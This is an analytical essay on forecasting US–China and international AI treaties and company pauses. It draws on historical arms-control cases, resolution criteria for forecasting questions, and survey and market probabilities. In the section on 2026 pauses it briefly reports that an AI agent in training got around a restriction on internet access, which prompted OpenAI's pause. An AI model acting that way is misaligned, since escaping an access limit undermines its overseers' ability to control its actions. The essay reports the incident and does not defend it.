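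The deadlock, which had looked like a bad sign, led the ban's supporters to leave the forum. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a total ban. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban at the time. Maslen and Herby, who took part for the Red Cross, describe in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) how the organisers made success more likely. Experts met in Vienna in February 1997 and in Bonn in April. Only governments that had endorsed the project could vote at the final conference, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. In December, 121 governments signed.

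The United States was not among them. It had asked for an exception for Korea, and the others refused. Russia and China also stayed out. The sequence of deadlock and breakaway was a good indicator of whether there would be a treaty, but a poor indicator of whether it would bind the main military powers. Anyone applying this case to today's consensus talks on autonomous weapons should specify which outcome they are forecasting.

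### Similar signs, different endings

Efforts to agree on international control of atomic energy failed after 1946, even though almost every favourable sign was present that year. The atomic bomb had just destroyed two cities. The UN General Assembly had set up a commission on atomic energy, and the United States, the only country with the bomb, offered under the Baruch Plan to give it up once international control was in place. The commission's scientists, including its Soviet members, found no scientific reason to think control was impossible. But the Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before inspections began, while the United States wanted inspections first. The Soviet Union also offered no way to verify its own proposals, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *History of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*.

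Technical talks and hotlines do not always lead to treaties. In 1958, the same year as the conference on detecting nuclear tests, experts also met in Geneva to discuss preventing surprise attack. According to FAS, that conference ended without conclusive results. A forecaster who counted technical talks as a sign of a coming treaty would have rated the two conferences much the same beforehand. The United States and China agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998, but in the 28 years since, they have concluded no treaty limiting each other's weapons.

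The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 followed a framework convention signed in 1992, just as the Montreal Protocol had followed an earlier one. It took effect in 2005, but the United States never ratified it. The Senate had given clear warning in July 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that bound rich countries alone. In a paper accepted for publication that same month, Maxwell and Briscoe argued that the costs of climate policy would fall on concentrated interests while the benefits would be widely spread, whereas the ozone treaty had offered gains to a few large producers and spread its costs among many users. Their judgement deserves extra weight because they made it before Kyoto.

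| Precursor | Present before a treaty (lead time) | Absent before a treaty | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Test ban (under 7 weeks); non-proliferation (5 years) | Ozone and landmines, where it was irrelevant | US–China hotline, 1998 |
| Unilateral restraint | Test ban (5 years 4 months); landmines (23 months) | Ozone, unless national bans count | Test moratorium, which collapsed in 1961 |
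| Technical talks | Test ban (5 years); ozone (over 10 years); landmines (10 months) | No clear case | Atomic energy, 1946; surprise attack, 1958 |
| Framework convention | Ozone (30 months) | Test ban, non-proliferation | Climate convention, 1992, for American membership of Kyoto |
| Industry shift | Ozone (12 months) | Test ban, non-proliferation, landmines | DuPont's promise in the 1970s |
| Domestic law in a leading state | Ozone (9½ years) | Test ban, non-proliferation; landmines had only laws in smaller powers | American spray ban, for any forecast of a treaty by the early 1980s |
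| Crisis | Test ban (9 months); ozone (28 months) | Landmines, a long-standing harm | Hiroshima, 1945; U-2, 1960; Berlin, 1961 |

In each successful case in these rows, someone who had been blocking an agreement changed position, or the others bypassed them. Khrushchev dropped his demand for a comprehensive ban, Kennedy took up the Irish idea, DuPont and then Reagan came to support an agreement, and the landmine campaigners moved to a different forum. The Soviet government in 1946 and the US Senate in 1997 did not change position. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Jane Vaynman's book on arms control, attributes some openings to uncertainty created by political change at home, including new leaders, which fits 1961. But the pattern was identified in hindsight, and it is partly true by definition, because blockers must give way in any agreement that includes them.

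### Why a list of successes is not enough

Studying only cases that ended in a treaty is called *selection on the outcome*. It cannot give a likelihood ratio because it leaves out how often a given sign appeared when no treaty followed.

In a hypothetical example, technical talks preceded eight of ten treaties. If talks also took place in 20 of 100 failed efforts, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and talks should raise a 15% estimate of success to 41%. If they took place in 80 of the 100 failures, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 15%. A forecaster cannot tell which case applies by studying only the ten treaties, because they are the same in both.

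Adding famous failures only partly solves the problem. People remember the Baruch Plan and Kyoto because both got a long way, so such failures will show more promising signs than most. Comparing treaties only with near-misses will therefore make useful signs look worthless. Many proposals fail much earlier. Eisenhower proposed on 21 July 1955 that the superpowers open their skies to each other's aircraft, and Moscow definitively rejected the idea two weeks later, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), which deliberately includes failures among its cases. A proper test would list every serious proposal in a period and record the signs present before anyone knew the result. The table above does neither, so ratios calculated from it would be misleading.

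### How often rivals reach agreement at all

Forecasts of an international AI agreement should start from a low probability. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe arms control as exceedingly rare in history, even though both rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less. A numerical base rate is harder to give because it depends on which years one counts.

FAS calls the 1963 hotline the first agreement between Washington and Moscow alone to deal concretely with the dangers of nuclear weapons. At the start of 1963, a forecaster could therefore have counted 16 full years since the Baruch Plan without such an agreement. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from such records, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which gives a 1 in 18 chance, or about 6%, for the coming year. The hotline and the test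 ban both followed within eight months. The superpowers signed at least one nuclear arms agreement in five of the ten years from 1963 to 1972, counting treaties that included other states. The same rule applied to that decade gives 50%.

Forecasters disagree about whether relations between the United States and China in late 2026 are closer to US-Soviet relations in 1950 or in 1963, and a base rate cannot settle that. These counts also include hotlines, so the rate for more demanding agreements would be lower.

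### From these cases to AI

The argument for applying this history to AI has four premises: rivals have accepted limits on technologies they valued, observable signs preceded those limits, these signs were more common before treaties than before failed attempts at a treaty, and AI is similar enough to the earlier cases for the same signs to help predict AI agreements.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The cases partly support this scepticism. The superpowers gave up atmospheric tests but could still test underground, and the United States refused a landmine ban that covered Korea. But governments can change their minds about what is critical. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that nuclear superiority required testing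 "in all environments". They endorsed the test ban treaty once the White House accepted their conditions, which included better monitoring.

Signs did appear before the treaties, but the lead times range from weeks to more than a decade, so technical talks on AI that open in 2026 would be weak evidence about whether there will be a treaty by 2028. Four successes and a handful of failures are too few to establish that the signs are more common before treaties, especially since, with seven candidate signs, at least one was bound to fit the successes by luck.

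The difficulty of verification is the main reason to doubt that AI is similar enough to what earlier treaties covered. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. Khrushchev, for example, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The 1963 test ban avoided this problem because each side could detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not what it is computing, and an inspector let inside might learn military or commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses, and AI has many. AI negotiators could still begin with whatever is easiest to check, just as the test ban's negotiators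 dropped what they could not verify. That would make an agreement more likely, but it would also make the agreement more likely to leave out the most dangerous work.

Another difference is that a limit on training would restrict a frontier developer's main product, whereas CFCs were barely profitable for DuPont by 1986 and made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe also found that regulation hurts some companies less than their rivals, and that those companies can become allies of its supporters. This broader lesson could still apply to AI. The closest parallel to DuPont would be a developer with a safer kind of AI that customers would buy only if governments restricted the cheaper kind. That developer's support for a treaty would deserve more weight than a general promise to stop if AI proved dangerous. DuPont made roughly that promise about CFCs more than a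 decade before it stopped making them.

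## Writing a question about a treaty or a pause that can be resolved

A forecasting question asks how likely a stated event is by a stated date. Its *resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether it resolves as yes, no or annulled. Without such rules, two people can put the chance of a US–China agreement at 10% and 60% and discover years later that they had different agreements in mind. Several forecasting sites had open questions on AI treaties and pauses when 2026 began, and events that year tested their wording.

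### The parts of a question

A single verb can change the *event* being forecast. Metaculus, a site where volunteers enter probabilities without staking money, has run two nearly identical questions on a US–China treaty. One, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), is about being party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". The other, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about having signed one. A government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, so signing is easier. In 2024 forecasters gave signing by 2030 a 35% chance, against 20% for being party in Metaculus' October figures. Only 19 people had answered the signing version, so the verb may explain little of the gap.

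A *threshold* states how much must happen, such as how many states must join or how long a pause must last. The *deadline* needs the same care. Metaculus asked about a treaty "in the following years" and resolved the 2025 part as no on 1 January 2025, so "in 2025" evidently meant before that year began. A forecaster who assumed that "2030" ran to the end of 2030 would be allowing one year too many. Official deadlines can be ambiguous too. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts on September's dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". Talks on 27 November would fit the Chinese text, but a strict reader could call them late under the American one.

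A question's *source of truth* is the evidence that settles it and whoever judges that evidence. For US–China deals, the choice of source can decide the answer. A week after the Beijing summit in May, the two governments had largely kept to their own interpretations of what they had agreed, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Who judges depends on the platform. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, leaves rulings to its staff. On Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based rival, holders of a digital token called UMA vote when the outcome is ambiguous, according to Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?*

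*Edge cases* are events near the boundary between a yes and a no, and a good question author decides how to treat them before anyone has a stake in the answer. In *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety...*, users of Manifold, a play-money site, bet on whether the government would say during 2025 that it was closing its AI Safety Institute. The administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change of name that the question's author had apparently not planned for. A moderator called this a restructuring of the same body and resolved the question as no. One user objected that the new centre was arguably not about safety, so a yes would better fit the spirit of the question.

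*Annulment* cancels a question without a yes or a no. Sometimes this is by design. One Metaculus pair asked how likely a US–China AI treaty was if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and if it did neither. The TikTok condition was met, so the second question was annulled, and the first resolved as no. Annulment can also mean that the rules failed. Manifold's *US-China Trade Deal Before June?* resolved as "N/A" in May 2025, even though its rules required a finalised agreement, confirmed by both governments, with substantive terms on trade or tariffs. A Polymarket question with a longer window, Orrery's *US-China trade deal in 2025?*, resolved as yes. Frequent annulment harms a forecasting record, because people who judged a hard case well get no credit.

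### What would count as a treaty or a moratorium

September's dialogue is not binding, so it does not meet the criteria of either Metaculus treaty question. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The "party to" question remains open for 2030, 2035 and 2040.

A harder case would be a binding treaty that only required each government to report AI accidents to the other. Some forecasters might say that this treaty "monitors" AI development, since some accidents happen during training, while others might say it monitors only accidents. Forecasters who disagree about this are giving probabilities for different events.

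Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which has a deadline of the end of 2033, is far more detailed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) To resolve yes, it requires a halt or strict limit on frontier systems, "real enforcement mechanisms" and the participation of major powers. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count, and if it is unclear whether the parties intend to enforce the moratorium, the question resolves no by default. The market is still open.

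The rule on participation is met if the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt the moratorium, or if a smaller coalition adopts it and commits itself to sanctions and credible threats of escalation against everyone else. The question could therefore resolve yes if a US-led group stopped its own frontier training and threatened China's data centres. A halt agreed by the United States and China alone would count only if they threatened other countries. This makes the market's probability a poor guide to whether the two leading countries will reach an agreement, even though the question was written carefully.

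The draft agreement that Finke analysed, with the NATO states and China as members, would also be difficult to judge, because the resolver would have to decide whether signatures from individual European governments count as adoption by the European Union.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic pause in 2026?

Three partial stops followed the summer's security incidents. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several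 weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported this as a pause in training its latest models.

All three were pauses in the ordinary sense but not moratoriums, because each company acted alone. Whether they would count in a question on a forecasting site depends on the question's wording.

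Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024) has the strictest wording. It asked about a pause on "all training runs above a certain size" before 2026. Its criteria, which appear in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required the company to cite safety reasons but added that "the length of the pause does not matter". Forecasters gave it 0.1% in November 2025, weeks before the deadline, according to a listing beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). The official outcome is unconfirmed.

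If the deadline had been a year later, OpenAI's two-week pause would have been long enough, but it covered only one kind of training, not all large runs. A determined trader could still claim a yes because the criteria never specify the "certain size". By holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, OpenAI held back every planned run of that kind above a slightly smaller size. The September statement would also be disputable because OpenAI defined its limit by capability, not size. The statement's wording also leaves unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to the training or only to inference (running a finished model).

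Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract is much broader. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. On a literal reading, OpenAI met that test in August. The remaining doubt is over what evidence counts. The contract terms allow releases from the four companies as well as reporting by *The New York Times*. The short rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) cite only the newspaper, so a bettor who read only those might think a company's own announcement was not enough. The contract provides for early expiry once a qualifying pause occurs, but whether Kalshi has paid out is unconfirmed.

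Read literally, the market's terms may be too broad. A trader quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* called the question "so weird" in January, because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. If every such delay counted, the market should have closed soon after it opened in December 2024. It was still trading in June 2026, which suggests that Kalshi's staff wanted more than a routine delay, but the written terms do not define what else is required.

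| Pause in 2026 | All runs above a certain size (Metaculus, with a later deadline) | Any model or research (Kalshi) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Probably no, but disputable | Yes |
| Anthropic, August | No | Probably yes |
| OpenAI, September | Disputable | Yes |

Another Manifold market also counts delayed product releases if the company cites safety as the primary reason. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked about pauses that companies made "because they detect dangerous capabilities". It closed at the end of 2024 and resolved as no for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 13 January 2025. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 might also have failed to meet this condition, since the company was responding to what its agents had done and to weaknesses in its controls. When a question includes a clause about motive, the resolver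 has to decide why a company acted, and a company in trouble has reasons to describe its motives selectively.

### Did the two governments open a channel?

Polymarket asked whether Trump or his administration would announce a "U.S.-China AI safety channel" by 22 May 2026. The rules, reproduced on the market-tracking site Struct, covered any "communication channel, dialogue, or alternative formal communication mechanism" on AI safety, risk or governance. The announcement had to be definitive, but the channel did not have to be operating.

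Beijing announced a dialogue after the summit, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in the newsletter Geopolitechs. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails for AI. At that point the White House had not officially confirmed a dialogue, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A Chinese statement does not meet the rule about an American announcement, but resolvers may also rely on "a consensus of credible reporting". It is unclear from the rules whether that reporting must show that Washington announced the dialogue or only that the dialogue exists.

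The outcome was probably yes. After the deadline, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit* listed the contract at 100 cents, the full payout for yes. But the tracker also showed a pending dispute in the group of seven related markets, and the final ruling is unconfirmed.

September's announcement would also have met Polymarket's definition of a channel. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue, and that alone qualifies, even though the incident channel was only promised. A question that required a working incident channel would still have been open in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" one, and two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as under development.

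### A restriction that came after release

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend both models entirely for several weeks to comply. The institute ruled that the directive did not meet its criterion because Anthropic had already released the models.

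The ruling follows the question's wording. Some forecasters who expected a late date had relied on the same distinction, arguing that governments usually regulate a model's deployment and use but don't interfere with the decision to publish it. The directive fitted that argument, so counting it as a yes would have penalised them for being right. But "not yet" was a misleading answer for anyone who wanted to know whether a major government would force a leading model offline. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is arguably a stronger step than delaying a new one.

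OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a closer case. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to delay the model's full rollout and split access into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. The institute said it would watch whether government actions on GPT-5.6 met the criterion. That depends on whether "initial public release" means the first day anyone outside the company can use a model or the first day everyone can.

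### Precise questions and broad ones

A precise question can miss the event that people care about, while a broad one can resolve as yes because of events they don't care about. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of serious international restraint on AI by some date (all figures here are invented). If a narrow question covers only four in ten of the forms that restraint might take, and nothing else, it has a 4% chance of resolving as yes. If it resolves as no, her estimate that serious restraint has occurred falls only to about 6%, because the question didn't cover most forms of restraint.

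A broad question covers every form of serious restraint, but it would also resolve as yes in 30% of the worlds without any. Its probability of a yes is 10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%, or 37%. After a yes, the chance that there is serious restraint is only 27%. She learns a lot from a yes to the narrow question or a no to the broad one, and little from the other two answers. Asking both questions takes little effort and is more informative than searching for a perfect wording.

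More detail can also introduce new mistakes. An automated system drafted Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark by the end of 2027?* (2026) from research papers. The question requires a joint document that names a specific set of tests. Mutual recognition of separate national tests would not count, and neither would the exchange of best practices that Bessent expects. Cabinet-level officials or their deputies must also endorse the document. The eligible Americans "include" the secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser, and the Chinese list starts with the foreign minister.

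The listed names suited the 2024 talks, which the State Department and the White House led for the US. But in 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, and neither is on the list. If they jointly endorsed a shared test, traders could argue over whether "include" allows officials who aren't named. A rule based on authority to commit the government would still have worked after the negotiators changed.

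### A drafted question on a binding agreement

*Will a binding agreement that restricts general-purpose AI be in force for both the United States and China before 1 January 2031?*

The question resolves as yes if, at any time from 1 January 2027 to 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2030, both countries have duties under the same written agreement, and the agreement does at least one of the following:

1. It caps the training compute, or another measurable property, of general-purpose AI models.
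2. It forbids developers to release or operate such models until they pass a test that the agreement identifies.
3. It stops a defined kind of training or deployment of such models for at least 180 days.
4. It gives the other country or an international body a right to inspect data centres or training records.

The restriction or right of inspection must cover private developers in both countries. A general-purpose model is one that its developer offers or intends for many unrelated tasks.

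The main source for resolving the question is the text of the agreement, as published by either government or the United Nations. News reports can draw attention to a text but cannot replace it. An agreement is binding if its wording creates duties under international law. Registration with the UN as a treaty is strong evidence of this, as are statements by both governments that the agreement is legally binding. A panel of three people, chosen before the question opens and including at least one specialist in treaty law, settles disputes by majority vote and publishes its reasons within 60 days.

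| Edge case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The president concludes an executive agreement without a Senate vote | Counts, if it binds the United States internationally |
| Both governments sign, but the duties have not begun | Does not count |
| Both governments formally apply the agreement before it enters into force | Counts, because the duties have begun |
| The two countries join a treaty with many members | Counts |
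| Each country passes a similar law without promising the other to keep it | Does not count |
| The agreement covers only weapons, nuclear command or another single use | Does not count |
| The only duty is to report incidents or hold talks | Does not count |
| The cap is higher than any training run so far | Counts, since nobody can reliably judge in advance whether a cap will matter |
| The text uses "super intelligence" or another name for AI | Counts |
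| The governments publish conflicting accounts and no agreed text | Does not count |
| One country withdraws or cheats after the agreement takes effect | Still counts |

The resolvers may annul the question only if both governments confirm that a binding agreement on AI is in force but keep secret the terms needed to apply the criteria. If the evidence is merely weak, the question resolves as no.

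Some of these rulings are debatable, but it matters more that forecasters know them before they answer. For example, a 170-day moratorium would fail the third condition and a very high cap would meet the first, although the moratorium might matter more. The question writer should correct errors publicly and only in the first few weeks. After that, any better wording should go in a new question.

### Weaker events that resolve sooner

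A question that stays open until 2031 gives forecasters little feedback. The following set starts with events that are much easier to achieve, and most of its questions resolve years earlier. Where a question says "both governments", each must have made its own public statement.

| Event | Deadline (end of day, UTC) |
|---|---|
| Both governments confirm that a round of the AI dialogue took place after 19 November 2026 | 31 January 2027 |
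| Both governments confirm that the incident channel is open and name the offices that staff it | 30 June 2027 |
| Both governments publish the same threshold for notifying each other of an incident | 31 December 2027 |
| A joint text identifies at least one test that both countries will require before a model's release | 31 December 2028 |
| Both governments confirm that they are negotiating a binding text on general-purpose AI | 31 December 2028 |
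| Both governments sign an agreement that would meet the drafted question once in force | 31 December 2029 |

The channel question is deliberately stricter than Polymarket's. It requires an open channel and named offices, so neither September's announcement nor Bessent's November speech would satisfy it.

These events need not happen in this order. Governments might negotiate a training limit after a disaster without agreeing on a notification threshold. They could also sign an agreement in March 2030 and bring it into force that summer. The signing question would then have resolved as no, and the main one would resolve as yes. To make signing at least as likely as entry into force, an author can add a second signing question that closes on the same day as the main one.

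## What published probabilities say and how far to trust them

In August 2025, 22 forecasters put the chance that the United States and China would both be party to an AI treaty by 2030 at 16%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. The percentage would look just as precise if it came from 2,000 people. Betting markets and expert surveys have also produced estimates for AI agreements and pauses, each with its own weaknesses.

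### Forecasts of a US–China treaty

The companion question, about signing such a treaty, had 19 forecasters on Metaculus around the start of 2025 and 26 by August.

| Version | Date of reading | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Treaty signed | Around January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
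| Treaty signed | August 2025 | 26% | 40% |

A forecast can fall because its deadline is closer, even if forecasters have not become more pessimistic. On Metaculus, the question about being party to a treaty stood at 20% in October 2024, with just over five years to go. If that chance was spread evenly over the period, a forecaster who learned nothing new would have given 17% by August 2025, so the passage of time explains most of the fall to 16%. But the forecast was still 19% in July 2025, so most of the drop came within weeks rather than gradually, probably because few people answer the question and the figure changes only when a handful of them revisit it. The forecast for the signing version fell from 59% to 40% for 2035, much more than the passage of time can explain, but the number of forecasters had also grown by more than a third, so newcomers may account for much of the change.

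The dates in each row overlap, since "by 2035" includes "by 2030". The August 2025 forecast gives a 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 and a 25% chance by 2035. Out of 100 imagined futures, 16 have a treaty by 2030, and 9 of the remaining 84 get one between 2030 and 2035. So if 2030 arrives without a treaty, the forecast implies that the chance of one in the next five years is 9 / 84, or about 11%. The 25% figure would no longer apply, because it includes the chance of a treaty by 2030.

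The same figures imply a chance of about 4% a year until 2030 and about 2% a year afterwards. Forecasters may have thought the late 2020s were more promising, but it is at least as likely that they answered each date separately without working out the yearly rates.

All of these forecasts predate the 2026 summits. With no news, a 16% chance in August 2025 would have shrunk to about 12% by December 2026. If a forecaster then applied a likelihood ratio of 1.6, the illustrative figure used earlier for a summit declaration, to September's dialogue, her estimate would rise to about 17%. A new forecast from a larger group would be more useful than this calculation.

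Forecasters were more doubtful about a weapons treaty. In October 2025, 48 people responding to Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

### A price for a pause

Kalshi's contract on a safety pause at a major AI company before 2027 traded near 10 cents in June 2026. The contract pays a dollar if the pause happens, so the price implied a probability of about 10%. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pause that seemed to meet the written terms.

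The traders may not have been badly wrong about OpenAI. They were pricing the chance that Kalshi's staff would rule that a pause had occurred, which is lower than the chance of a pause. A trader who thought a company pause had a 50% chance, but that the staff would count only one such pause in five, would also have paid 10 cents.

Prices for unlikely events in the distant future can also stay too high. A trader who buys "no" at 97 cents on a contract that settles in 2030 makes about 3% over more than three years if she is right. Unless the exchange pays interest, she would do better with a savings account, so she has little reason to push the price of "yes" from 3 cents down to 1.

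### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The 362 respondents placed international AI governance in 2035 on a 100-point scale between full fragmentation, where each major country runs its own competing framework, and full coherence, where all major countries share enforced rules. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports an average score of 32 and a median of 29, with higher scores meaning more coherence. More than 80% of the answers were below 50.

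A respondent's answer might come out at 32 because they are sure of a weak patchwork of shared rules, or because they expect either a strong regime or none at all. An average of 32 therefore does not mean a 32% chance of a treaty.

A later question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was closer to a treaty forecast. Respondents rated how likely it was that a multilateral treaty with binding duties on frontier AI would be in force by 2035. The treaty had to include verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting", like the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A bilateral treaty between the United States and China would not count, but a multilateral treaty that included neither could. The five possible answers ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and people attach very different numbers to such words. Brandt and Segal's account of the results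 discusses the questions around this one but doesn't break down its answers. The question was in the survey's third section, and 119 respondents had stopped after the second.

CFR then asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The most popular answer was an agreement between the United States and China, ahead of options including the European Union, a process led by the United Nations, and the United States with its close partners. Because the question was conditional, even respondents who thought a framework almost impossible had to pick a driver. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a US-China agreement "a dim prospect".

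CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and it does not claim that the sample is representative. Of the roughly 230 respondents who answered questions about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of what Chinese experts expect. In addition, 41% were 65 or older, and answers to at least one question differed widely by age. Only 32% of the oldest group expected a few actors to keep control of frontier AI, against 61% of those aged 35 to 49, so a younger sample might have changed CFR's headline result.

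The survey was also open during the Beijing summit in mid-May, so some respondents answered before Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue and others answered afterwards. All of them answered before September's announcements.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is better suited to measuring changes of opinion because it surveys the same pool of people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Not everyone answers each time. The second wave had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Those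 experts included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

The 50% forecast of a government restriction on a new AI release by 2030 comes from the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The median expert also gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary.

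This forecast concerned action by one government. The wave's published highlights include no question about a treaty, though an earlier wave covered security and geopolitics. An international restriction can follow a national one by many years. The United States banned CFC sprays nine and a half years before the Montreal Protocol, so even an accurate forecast of a national restriction would leave the date of any treaty highly uncertain.

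Organisers can also report a panel's forecasts in misleading ways. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error after the launch in how the institute had presented a question that asked people to predict others' judgements. The share of experts who will hold a view differs from the probability that the view is right. The institute revised its report and its announcement.

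### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a question with a yes or no answer it is:

*(probability given − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average of her scores on all her questions. Lower is better, a perfect record scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment Open (2025), a public forecasting site, asked when the United States and China would reach an agreement, with joint statements counting as agreements. The crowd's final forecast gave a 51% probability to the earliest of four periods, before 25 July 2025, and the question closed with that answer on 11 June. If this is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, its Brier score is (0.51 − 1)² = 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

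That comparison is unfair to the crowd, which had to divide its probability among four periods. When a question has several options, the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. The crowd gave the other periods 35%, 11% and 3%, so its total was about 0.38. An uninformed forecast of 25% for each period would have scored 0.75.

The crowd did worse on a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about how common joint US–China publications would be. It gave 21% to the range that proved correct and 44% to the next one up. Its score was 0.89, worse than the 0.80 it would have got by splitting its forecast evenly between the five ranges. The simple formula does not take into account how close a wrong range is to the correct one.

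A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, for example, the events to which she gives 10% happen about one time in ten. She could achieve this by quoting the base rate for everything, so calibration alone does not show that she can tell a promising negotiation from a hopeless one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of forecasting that the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

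### Small crowds and thin markets

By June 2026 about 1,700 people had answered Metaculus' question about when the first weakly general AI system would appear, compared with 22 who had answered the treaty question the year before. Averaging many forecasts helps because mistakes partly cancel out, but 22 volunteers with an interest in AI may read the same newsletters and make the same mistakes.

Some published probabilities are not anyone's forecast. In May 2026, Manifold listed a 25% chance that the official US–China dialogue would commit to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027. Nobody had traded on the market, so the 25% was apparently just the opening price. The automated system that drafted the question had estimated 7%.

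Betting real money does not solve this problem when there is little trading. On Polymarket, the price of a contract on a senior US–Iran meeting by the end of 2026 fell from about 38.5 cents to 22.5 in one week of November, and The Rio Times' *US-Iran Meeting Odds Fall to 22.5%* found no single reported cause. About $902,000 had been traded since the market opened, but only $7,800 of that in the previous 24 hours. The newspaper treats anything under $50,000 a day as thin, because a few bets can move the price. In principle, a trader who knows better can profit by correcting a wrong price, but in a market this small the profit may not be worth the time.

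A reader can guard against this by first checking the number of forecasters or recent trading volume, and by ignoring a change of a few points unless it lasts or appears on a second site.

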